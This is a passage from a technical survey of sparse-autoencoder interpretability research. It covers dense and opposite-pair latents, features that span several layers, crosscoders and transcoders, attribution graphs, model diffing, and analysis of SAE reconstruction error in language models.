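Getting the same result after training from a new random start rules out chance as the cause, but not a flaw that every run shares. In this case, researchers found the explanation by looking at which neurons the direction weighted and then working through the SAE's equations.

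A direct check would be to train without subtracting b and see whether the shared direction disappears. Anthropic did not report that check, though the notes mention experiments on larger models that confirmed some of the explanation's implications. Templeton and colleagues later used an encoder on Claude 3 Sonnet that did not subtract a bias, yet 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary died. This is indirect evidence that the subtraction is not why latents fail, though it can explain why the failed ones pointed the same way.

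Gao and colleagues found no separate ultra-rare cluster in their top-k SAEs, which still subtracted a bias but had no sparsity penalty. This is consistent with the penalty having caused the latents to fail. But their auxiliary loss could also explain the result, because it acted on any latent that had not fired for 10 million tokens and so would have pulled latents out of the range where the cluster had been.

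Nearly dead latents also appear when the activations don't come from a trained network. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic activations, found them in SAEs that allowed only about 15 active latents per input, even with an auxiliary loss. These latents still fired occasionally, which suggested that training had settled on a poor solution.

### The case for removing dense latents

Given this history, researchers had reason to suspect that dense latents were another training fault. They were hard to interpret, and some changes to training produced more of them. In early 2024, Anthropic researchers tried to avoid shrinkage with a sparsity penalty that levels off for strong activations. This improved reconstruction for the same number of active latents but made the latents much harder to interpret. The researchers traced the problem to an increase in latents that fired very often,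 some on more than 10% of tokens. They could not correct it and put the method aside.

Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in several SAEs trained on GPT-2 and found that the same ones recurred. One fired more and more as a text went on and was active on about 40% of tokens. Another fired less and less, a third responded most strongly to the first token, and a fourth responded to repetitive text. The ten densest latents also often included pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions. The less dense member of a pair always seemed uninterpretable, so they guessed that it served to cancel false activations of the other. They called the pairs symptoms of "optimization failure".

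Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a penalty to remove dense latents. The usual penalty in their SAEs counts active latents, so it depends only on the average density. It is the same for two latents with densities of 1% and 39% as for two with densities of 20% each. They added a term that grows with the square of the density, which penalizes the uneven pair more. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents, this largely eliminated the dense ones but made reconstruction modestly worse. Interpretability scores stayed about the same or improved when the researchers gave more weight to latents that fired more often.

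They were unsure whether this was progress. The dense latents might have had meanings that nobody had found, and the penalty might have split each one into several rarer latents that were just as hard to interpret. A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of their report that describes the penalty, raised the same objection. If the network has a subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) that is active on most tokens, the latents that describe it should be dense, and splitting them would make the dictionary a less accurate description of the network. One of the researchers replied that something like this was quite plausible.

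### Taking the dense directions away

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the activations or from training. They trained an SAE on the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents, and trained a new SAE on what was left of the activations. If training produces dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should appear. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

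The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned far fewer dense latents than the original or the control, at both dictionary sizes tested. Longer training did not remove dense latents from the ordinary SAEs. Their number levelled off within roughly the first 100,000 steps, whereas Bricken and colleagues had found that longer training killed ultra-rare latents.

The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* adds that SAEs trained from different starting weights learned the same dense subspace but different individual latents within it. This stability alone doesn't show that the subspace matters to the network, because the ultra-rare direction was also the same across runs.

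The removal test has a similar limit. Simon and colleagues found that a large constant offset in the activations produces latents that always fire, and that removing the offset eliminates them. A dense subspace made up only of such offsets would therefore also pass Sun and colleagues' test. This is plausible because some dense latents do point in much the same direction as the SAE's bias vector. The test shows that something in the activations causes dense latents, but we would need evidence about what the latents do to show that the network uses it.

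Sun and colleagues looked for such evidence in SAEs trained on each layer of Gemma 2 2B and found six groups:

| Group | What the latents follow | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Correlation with that distance |
| Context-binding | The topic currently under discussion, which differs from text to text | Steering the model's continuations |
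| Nullspace | How uncertain the model is about the next token | Removing the direction |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | The tokens each latent makes more or less likely |
| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words such as "the" | Prediction from parts of speech |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Similarity of direction |

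The nullspace group has the clearest link to how the network computes. To predict the next token, the model rescales its final activation vector to a standard size, a step called RMSNorm, then multiplies it by a matrix that gives every token a score. Some directions have almost no direct effect on the scores but still add to the vector's length. If the vector has a large component in one of these directions, rescaling shrinks all the other components, and the scores move closer together. The model can therefore make its prediction less certain without favouring any particular token.

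When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one such pair of latents, the model's predictions became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they held the RMSNorm scaling fixed, as expected if the model acts through the rescaling. This also explains why such latents are hard to interpret by the usual method, since the texts that activate them need not share a subject. Such latents made up 40% of the dense latents in the layer-25 SAE.

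Context-binding latents are harder to reconcile with treating the latent as the basic unit, because what they represent seems to depend on the text. In one text, a pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. To test this, the researchers let Gemma continue a text while they pushed its activations towards one latent or the other. A second language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. It found 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, compared with 71% when they came from other texts.

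If this reading is right, these latents work like labelled slots that the network fills with whatever the text is about, and have no fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that the pair has a fixed but very abstract meaning. Either way, a list that gives each latent one description would represent the pair badly.

The evidence for the other groups varies. A latent counted as following position if its rank correlation with distance was above 0.4, so it could also follow other things. Alignment with the main direction of variation describes a latent's geometry but not its purpose. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and they suspect some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer features. The title's claim that dense latents are features is well supported for some groups but still unproven for most individual latents.

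### Why one quantity needs two latents

Sun and colleagues also found that the opposite pairs were common. They compared each latent's encoder and decoder directions with those of every other latent, multiplied the two similarities, and took the highest product as the latent's score. A latent with an exact opposite scores 1, since both similarities are −1. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in GPT-2 as well as Gemma, and in two types of SAE.

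Such pairs are easy to explain if the network stores a signed quantity s along a direction d, for example a scale from negative to positive sentiment. The activation then contains s·d, where s can be above or below zero. An SAE latent can't be negative, so a single latent pointing along d represents only the positive values. A second latent, pointing the other way, covers the rest:

s·d = ReLU(s)·d + ReLU(−s)·(−d)

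At most one latent in the pair is active at a time. A single latent can also represent s, because the SAE's decoder adds a constant vector to every reconstruction. If that constant is set at the lowest value of s, the latent can represent everything above it. Dorrell worked out which arrangement gives the lower loss.

Suppose s takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often. If the constant is −2, one latent has to supply 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, for a total penalty of 10. If the constant is 0, two opposite latents supply 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, for a lower total of 6. Now suppose s is 0 on seven tokens out of ten and 1, 2 and 3 on the others. If the constant is 0, one latent is enough and the penalty is 6. Moving the constant to 1 would raise the penalty to 10.

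In general, the penalty is the sum of the distances between the data and the constant, so it is smallest when the constant is the median. If s is at its lowest value more than half the time, that value is the median and the SAE needs only one latent. Otherwise there are data on both sides of the median and the SAE needs two latents, one for each side. A third latent for unusually large values would not help, because the only unit vectors along a line are d and −d. Since no more than half the data can lie on either side of the median, neither latent should fire on more than half of all tokens. This fits the densities of 10% to 50% researchers had reported.

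Gao and colleagues had therefore noticed a real pattern but misinterpreted it. Successful training should produce a pair of opposite latents for a dense signed quantity. The quantity is a real property of the activations, but the SAE splits it into two latents, so counting latents would give two features where the network has one direction.

The calculation applies most directly to SAEs that penalise the sum of the activities, as in the original design. The SAEs that Sun and colleagues studied instead limit the number of active latents. In the example with five values, a single latent is active for four of them, and the pair also has one active latent for four of them, so counting active latents doesn't favour either arrangement. Dorrell acknowledges that the theory leaves out the differences between SAE designs. Something else, such as how training initially sets the constant, may contribute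 to the pairs in Sun and colleagues' SAEs.

If requiring latents to be non-negative causes the dense pairs, allowing negative values should remove them. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes an SAE that keeps the k entries furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. Dorrell reports that dense pairs disappear in SAEs of this kind, which is the most direct evidence that the constraint is responsible.

Signed latents have not always helped, though. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they cut reconstruction error by 30–40% on some synthetic data but, contrary to earlier results, increased it on activations from a language model and a vision model. Most features in those models may be either present or absent, with no meaningful opposite. If so, an SAE would need signed latents only for the dense directions. Sun and colleagues propose something similar, reserving part of the dictionary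 for dense subspaces.

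## Why did units confined to one layer stop being enough?

Researchers normally train a separate SAE on each layer's activations, so every latent belongs to one layer. If these latents are the right unit, a latent in layer 6 should be a different part of the network from any latent in layer 5. The transformer's design already makes that doubtful, because each layer passes on almost everything it receives.

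### The residual stream

Every token has its own residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps as follows, where x is the vector that enters the layer:

x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token separately. Both add their output to the existing vector, so the stream after layer 6 is the starting vector plus everything added so far. If layer 2 adds a direction for French, that direction remains after layer 6 unless something cancels it, and the SAEs for layers 2 to 6 may each learn it. This is persistence, where one layer computes a feature and later layers carry it forward.

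Cross-layer superposition is the stronger claim that several layers each compute part of a feature, so no single layer contains all of it. Researchers could miss such a feature, whereas they count a persistent feature several times. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that sparse dictionaries target features that lie within one layer.

### Copies in successive layers

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), Balcells, Lerner and colleagues looked for copies of latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small, using public SAEs with 24,576 latents for each of the model's 12 layers. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and correlated the activity of each latent with that of every latent in the next layer. They counted a latent as passed through if its highest correlation was at least 0.95.

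One chain of latents responded to panic in six successive layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. GPT-3.5 had labelled each latent separately, with labels ranging from the word "panic" to a sense of urgency or crisis. Someone reading the labels could easily have counted the chain as several features.

Yet more than half of the latents at each layer had no such close match in the next, and in later layers the share rose to 80%. Balcells and colleagues checked whether the next layer's SAE had missed these features by looking for the unmatched latents' directions in its reconstruction error, and found no sign of them. They suspected that the features had split or merged. However, their check would have missed a feature that was still present but pointed in a new direction.

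How common the copies seem depends on how researchers match them. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that paired latents one to one across layers and concluded that most change relatively little. Requiring a correlation of 0.95 is much stricter than pairing each latent with its best available match.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual streams of all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on in later layers. Over many tokens, latents were active at several layers, but for any one token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. The variance in the layer at which a latent was active was about a hundred times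 greater across tokens than within a single token.

This is evidence against features keeping the same direction through every layer, but a feature could still persist while its direction changes. Lawson and colleagues tried to account for such changes with the tuned lens, a learned map that translates each layer's activations into the terms of the last layer, and got similar results. But the lens applies one map to all the features in a layer, so it may not help if their directions change in different ways. Their SAE also kept only the 32 strongest latents per vector, so a persistent feature could drop out of that set as later layers added stronger ones.

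Copies of the same feature across layers also make circuits hard to read. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical network with two features present in five successive layers, which it combines into a third feature present in the last three. The computation involves three features and two arrows, but a separate SAE for each layer would produce 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents in total, and most of the arrows between them would show only that a feature causes itself one layer later.

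The copies can also mislead researchers about where a computation happens. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes latents that promote verbs as the next word. The study had assigned them to layers 4 and 5, but concluded that they belonged to the matrix that turns the final vector into word scores, because they corresponded closely to directions in that matrix.

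### One feature from several layers

Suppose a neuron in layer 5 fires for French recipes and contracts, while a neuron in layer 6 fires for French recipes and poems. Both add the same direction d to the residual stream. A French recipe produces 2d, but a contract or a poem produces only d. A later neuron with a threshold of 1.5 along d responds only to French recipes.

Neither MLP identifies a French recipe by itself. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security" worked the same way, but within one layer. An SAE trained on the output of layer 5 would find a latent for both recipes and contracts, which looks polysemantic. An SAE trained on the residual stream after layer 6 could still find the complete feature. Cross-layer superposition is therefore mainly a problem for researchers who want to know what each MLP contributes.

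Lindsey and colleagues argued that we should expect transformers to spread a single step of computation across several layers. Every layer adds its output to the same sum, so two neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel, except that the later layer can also read the earlier one's output. If a network has more layers than a computation has steps, there is little reason for each step to stay within one layer.

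A separate theoretical argument came from scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. In *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, Katta (2024) argued that two common assumptions can't both be true. One is that superposition within a layer fully explains how networks represent features, and the other is that two models with the same data and performance learn identical features. Features that extend over several layers would resolve the conflict, but so would the two models learning different features, so the argument supports cross-layer features only indirectly.

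### The crosscoder

Lindsey and colleagues proposed a dictionary that covers all layers at once, which they called a crosscoder. It computes one list of latent activities f from the activations aˡ of every layer l, and then rebuilds each layer from that list:

f = ReLU(Σₗ W_encˡ aˡ + b_enc)

âˡ = W_decˡ f + b_decˡ

A latent has a single activity for the whole network but a separate decoder vector for each layer. This means a feature can change direction from layer to layer and still count as one latent, as long as it occurs on the same tokens. Lawson and colleagues' SAE instead required the direction to stay the same. The training loss is

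loss = Σₗ ‖aˡ − âˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₗ ‖W_decˡ,ᵢ‖

The penalty multiplies each latent's activity by the sum of the lengths of its decoder vectors. A latent that writes to ten layers therefore adds about as much to the penalty as ten single-layer latents of the same strength. Lindsey and colleagues chose this form so that they could compare the loss directly with that of ordinary SAEs. Merging single-layer copies of a feature into one latent does not reduce the penalty, but it frees places in the dictionary for other features.

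A crosscoder trained on the residual stream of an 18-layer model had a substantially lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, which shows that the layers share a good deal of structure. However, at large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training computation to reach the same loss. Its advantage was much larger when the comparison used the number of latents active across the whole model, partly because a crosscoder latent counts once however many layers it covers.

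The length of a latent's decoder vector at each layer shows how much the latent matters there. For most latents, the length peaked at one layer and fell on either side, abruptly for some but gradually for many, and many still had substantial vectors in most or all layers. The vectors' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would produce, but they changed considerably even where the vectors stayed long.

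A further experiment suggested why the directions drift. The researchers trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on that MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. On average, a shared latent's direction before the MLP was only weakly related to its direction in the output. The MLP seemed to preserve the meaning of many features while writing them in a different direction.

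There was no natural limit to how many layers a latent should cover. When Lindsey and colleagues restricted each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, performance improved steadily as they widened the window, without levelling off.

These results are good evidence that features persist across layers while their directions change, but weaker evidence for cross-layer superposition, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged. Joint computation across several layers would produce a vector that grows from layer to layer, but one layer could also compute the whole feature and the next could amplify it. A direct test would remove the earlier layer's contribution from the later layer's input. If the layers work in parallel, the later layer should still add its part of the feature.

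Researchers therefore had much more theory than observation to support cross-layer superposition. Lawson and colleagues credit Chris Olah and Templeton and colleagues with suggesting, earlier in 2024, that models may represent concepts through simultaneous activity in several layers. The crosscoder followed within months, before anyone had shown a particular feature that only several layers together could represent. Theory and observation matched more closely for persistence. The equations of the residual stream predict copies of features in later layers, and researchers found them, but the equations did not predict how often the copies would change direction or disappear.

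### From describing activations to tracing computation

SAEs and crosscoders describe what activations contain, but they don't show how an MLP turns one feature into another. A latent's direction usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the effect of an earlier latent on a later one depends on the input. A researcher might find that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent in one text and still not know whether English surnames would also activate that later latent.

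Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this with transcoders. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output:

TC(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A transcoder approximates the MLP with a much wider layer of units, called latents, few of which are active at a time. Once transcoders have replaced the MLPs, the direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one is the earlier latent's activity times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector. This dot product is the same for every input.

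The transcoders were about as easy to interpret as SAEs. Without knowing which latents came from which method, the researchers judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents interpretable. They also tried to work out what some latents did from their connections, without reading any text that activated them. One latent in GPT-2 Small drew on earlier latents for semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets. The researchers guessed that it fired on semicolons between academic citations, then confirmed this by reading the texts that activated it.

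Each of these transcoders still covered a single layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combined them with the idea behind the crosscoder. In their cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of that layer's MLP and of every later MLP. The prediction for layer ℓ is

ŷˡ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) aᵏ, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

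where aᵏ holds the activities of the latents that read from layer k.

Ameisen and colleagues then replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions. With 10 million latents, this replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which they used 30 million latents.

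For individual prompts, researchers built a closer approximation of the original model by adding back the transcoder's errors and reusing the original run's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. This local replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because of these corrections.

They used it to draw attribution graphs, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs and "error nodes" for what the transcoder missed. Each arrow shows how much one node directly adds to another. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completed the abbreviation with "DAG". The graph had three main paths to this output, which started at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and went through latents for saying D, A and G in the right places. Suppressing the latents for one of these words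 in the original model weakened the later latents on its path, as expected from the graph.

Graphs from cross-layer transcoders were simpler than those from per-layer transcoders. On a prompt that matched Zagreb with Croatia and then gave Copenhagen, the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer graph replaced these with latents in layer 1. For an example prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. In another example, the share of influence on the output that researchers could trace back to the input tokens rose from 37% to 61%.

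Other groups have since built such tools. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports that the transcoders explained 70–80% of the variance in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Training a dictionary with 65,536 latents per layer for the Llama model took 17 hours on eight high-end processors.

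### Can one latent skip a step?

Letting one latent write to several layers makes these graphs simpler, but it can also make them wrong. Suppose a network recognises Copenhagen in layer 3, uses that to activate Denmark in layer 6, and uses Denmark to predict "krone" in layer 9. A cross-layer latent for Copenhagen can write to all three layers. If its decoder vectors match what each MLP adds, the transcoder predicts every output correctly, but the graph shows an arrow straight from Copenhagen to "krone", with Denmark playing no part.

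The training objective can encourage a transcoder to represent two steps as one whenever the early latents can predict the later result. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty depends on the length of a latent's concatenated decoder vectors. If a latent already has one vector of length 1, adding a second of the same length raises the total from 1 to √2, or about 1.41. Activating a separate latent in the later layer would instead raise the combined length of the two latents to 2. The penalty also levels off for larger values, which further favors the single latent.

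Ameisen and colleagues recognised that a cross-layer graph might misrepresent the network's mechanism. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthened each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this exchange, and they wrote that it misrepresents the mechanism if the exchange really occurs in the network. They also noted that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the network's.

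Researchers tested the graphs by intervening in the original model. They removed latents one at a time and measured the effects on later latents. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted, so the graphs are useful for choosing what to test. The researchers also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 but a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for identifying which nearby latents affect each other than for tracing the whole route from input to output.

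Penalising each decoder vector separately, as the crosscoder does, would remove the lower penalty for skipping steps, but it would not favour the steps that the network takes. Per-layer transcoders make long jumps impossible, but they bring back the repeated latents that led researchers to look across layers. A long chain in a per-layer graph also doesn't prove that the network works in that many steps, since two layers working in parallel can look like a sequence.

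Lindsey and colleagues had already described this trade-off in 2024. In their view, each move, first from neurons to SAE latents and then to crosscoders, takes researchers further from the literal network. They thought a simplified account could still be worth it, as long as researchers keep track of the errors.

### False differences between two models

A crosscoder can cover two models instead of two layers, and Lindsey and colleagues used one to study what fine-tuning had changed in Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained it with a million latents on the middle layer of the base and fine-tuned models. Almost all latents had substantial decoder vectors in both models, but four to five thousand seemed to belong only to the base model, and a similar number only to the fine-tuned one. Most of these exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable.

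Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive latents tended to be denser and more polysemantic than the others. If each exclusive latent stood for something specific that fine-tuning had added or removed, one might expect them to be sparser and less polysemantic.

The sparsity penalty can also make a shared feature look exclusive. Suppose a concept has a strength of 2 in the base model and 0.4 in the fine-tuned model, and λ is 1. The crosscoder chooses a decoder length u for each model, and when the latent's activity is 1, the loss for a true strength s is

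(s − u)² + λu

This is smallest at u = s − λ/2, or at u = 0 if s − λ/2 is negative. The base model gets a decoder vector of length 1.5 and the fine-tuned model gets one of length zero. The latent then seems specific to the base model, even though fine-tuning only weakened the concept.

Lindsey and colleagues discussed another penalty, which treats a latent's decoder vectors as one long vector. In this example it would shrink both strengths by about a quarter, to 1.5 and 0.3, so the concept would remain visible in both models. They preferred the sum of lengths for finding latents specific to a layer or model, though the property that helps it bring out real differences can also create false ones.

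The sum of lengths also doesn't favour one shared latent over two exclusive ones. A shared latent with lengths of 1.5 and 1.5 has a penalty of 3, and so do two latents of length 1.5 together, one for each model. Limiting the number of active latents, as a top-k SAE does, would favour the shared latent because it counts as one latent instead of two. Researchers can also look for the supposedly missing direction in the other model's activations before they conclude that fine-tuning removed it.

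### Attention heads and token positions

A feature might be spread across attention heads as well as layers. Each layer has several heads, and each head separately selects which earlier tokens to read. Attention superposition is the idea that several heads carry out one such operation together, so that no single head shows it clearly. Olah recalled in Anthropic's July 2024 notes that a year earlier he would have ranked this as a very minor problem, far behind ordinary superposition.

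The problem became more pressing with attribution graphs, because they take attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph showed that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that name, which is the interesting part of the computation. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also failed to show how the model identified the correct answer.

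Ameisen and colleagues suspected that studying attention heads one by one could mislead researchers if a behaviour is spread across several of them. They suggested training dictionaries on attention layers or replacing the layers, but did not measure how widely behaviours are spread across heads. The case for attention superposition is therefore still mostly theoretical, much like the case for superposition across MLPs in different layers.

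A feature might also extend over token positions. The clearest theory concerns recurrent networks, which read one input at a time and have to carry forward whatever they will need later. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a task in which a network must reproduce d features after a delay of τ steps. The network has to hold d(τ + 1) values at once, which are the features' current values and those from the previous τ steps. In the small networks that the survey discusses, a two-dimensional state held five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and one with any longer delay. A transformer has less need to store earlier features in its current state because its attention heads can read from earlier tokens.

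For language models, the work on token positions began with a practical problem. An SAE gives a separate list of active latents for every token, so even a short conversation can produce thousands of activations to read, many of them about syntax or particular words. In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme described turn-averaged SAEs, which are trained on the residual stream averaged over all the tokens in one user or assistant turn. Each turn then has a single short list of latents.

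They compared this with an ordinary SAE on the middle layer of the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents were related to arithmetic and digits, while the strongest turn-averaged latent was related to incorrect answers to number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both kinds of latent on a larger set of turns. It preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. When it used the latents to pick out a turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-averaged latents and 95% with the ordinary ones, which often recorded specific words.

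The preference for turn-averaged latents doesn't show that the network spreads those properties over a whole turn. The model might represent "incorrect answer" weakly at every token, or strongly at a few tokens after the mistake, and the average could look the same either way. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to measure the turn-averaged direction at each token and test where removing it changes the model's behaviour.

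## What does the part an SAE cannot rebuild tell us?

An SAE almost never rebuilds an activation exactly. If latents are the right unit, the part left over, called the error, should be noise or features that a larger dictionary would pick up. At first, researchers used the size of the error mainly to compare SAEs. In 2024 some began to study the error itself, to find out whether the network uses anything in it and whether larger dictionaries can remove it.

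### How researchers measure the error

One measure compares the SAE with a guess that ignores the input. If h is an activation, ĥ its reconstruction and μ the average activation, the fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − μ‖²)

FVU is 0 for a perfect SAE and 1 for one that does no better than always outputting μ. Many papers report 1 − FVU, the fraction of variance explained.

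FVU counts all errors of the same length equally, although the network's output may depend heavily on some directions and not at all on others. Researchers therefore also replace h with ĥ in the network and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. To put the result on a scale, they often compare it with the effect of setting h to zero. Suppose the network's loss is normally 2, rises to 12 with zeros and rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction avoids 9.8 of the 10 points of loss that zeroing adds, so the SAE scores 98%.

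Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor SAE gets a high score. Their SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on GPT-4 by this measure. But when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The second figure gives a much better idea of how much the reconstruction misses.

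### Does a larger dictionary remove the error?

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their errors. For n latents, of which k are active at a time, it has the form

FVU = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, while B(k) is a floor that depends only on k. With 32 active latents, the fitted values give a floor of 0.20 and a total FVU of about 0.36 for one million latents and 0.30 for 16 million. Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many latents.

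The researchers had not expected a floor on the error, because a large enough dictionary can store every activation separately, but the formula fitted substantially worse without one. They guessed that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, perhaps including pure noise. To test how noise behaves, they trained SAEs on random vectors with 768 dimensions. Doubling the dictionary cut the error by only about 3%, compared with about 16% on GPT-2 activations of similar size. Error that shrinks this slowly would look like a floor over any range of dictionary sizes that is practical to train. The fitted floor is therefore good evidence that some of the error shrinks very little as dictionaries grow, but it doesn't prove that the error ever stops falling or identify what is left.

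### Is the error worse than random damage?

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested how SAE errors affect GPT-2 Small by replacing activations with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predicted probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, and shrinkage did not cause the difference. The result suggested that SAEs systematically lose information the network needs, and that a low reconstruction error could be misleading.

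However, the comparison depends on what counts as random. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, report that the effect disappeared in follow-up work with a different baseline, which moved each activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations. This is probably because activations from real texts hardly vary along most directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the network may respond little to changes in those directions. SAE errors seem to lie in directions along which activations do vary. If so, the errors are harmful, but no more so than other realistic changes of the same size.

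### How much of the error is predictable?

Engels and colleagues studied the error vector e = h − ĥ for 329 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map from h to e on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The error's squared length was easier to predict, and a linear probe explained 70% to 95% of its variance for most SAEs.

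A missing feature would produce this kind of predictability. Suppose the network stores a rare feature along a direction r of length one, perpendicular to the others, and the SAE has no latent for it. The error is then the part of h that lies along r:

e = (r · h) r

This is a linear function of h, so a linear map can recover it exactly. When an SAE activates the wrong latents, its errors depend on h in a more complicated way, and a linear map should mostly fail to recover them.

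The map was doing more than correcting for shrinkage. If an SAE made every activation 10% too short, its error would be a tenth of h, so the predicted error would point in the same direction as h, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues then compared SAEs of different sizes with about the same number of active latents. The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as the SAEs grew. The rest, which they called nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models, even though the largest SAEs were many times the size of the smallest. In other layers, it fell somewhat with size. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

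New SAEs trained on the nonlinear part of the error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. The latents learned from the nonlinear part were also about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features. The network still uses the nonlinear part. When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction, the network's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

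### What could the error consist of?

Several causes could be at work at once, and they predict different things:

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Rare features not yet learned | Error that a linear map can predict and a larger dictionary reduces |
| Dense features | Error that a linear map can largely predict but a larger dictionary hardly reduces |
| Features with several dimensions | Groups of latents that share a plane or a larger flat space |
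| Curved manifolds | More remaining error in layers where the activations curve more |
| Encoder failure | Less error if a better method chooses latents from the same dictionary |

The evidence is strongest for rare features. The predictable part of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows, and stitching experiments by Leask and colleagues had already shown that small dictionaries lack some of the features in larger ones.

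Dense features could explain why some predictable error seems to remain however large the SAE is. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated their curves to much larger dictionaries, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error. If the extrapolation is right, the gap is predictable error that no larger dictionary would remove. We would expect such a gap if some features are active on most tokens and an SAE can use only a few latents at a time. Sun and colleagues found that many dense latents track real quantities, which makes this explanation plausible.

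Engels and colleagues tested directly whether the SAE's encoder was causing the error, since it chooses latents in a single step and may miss the best combination. They kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that adds latents one by one to fit whatever is still unexplained. This reduced total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

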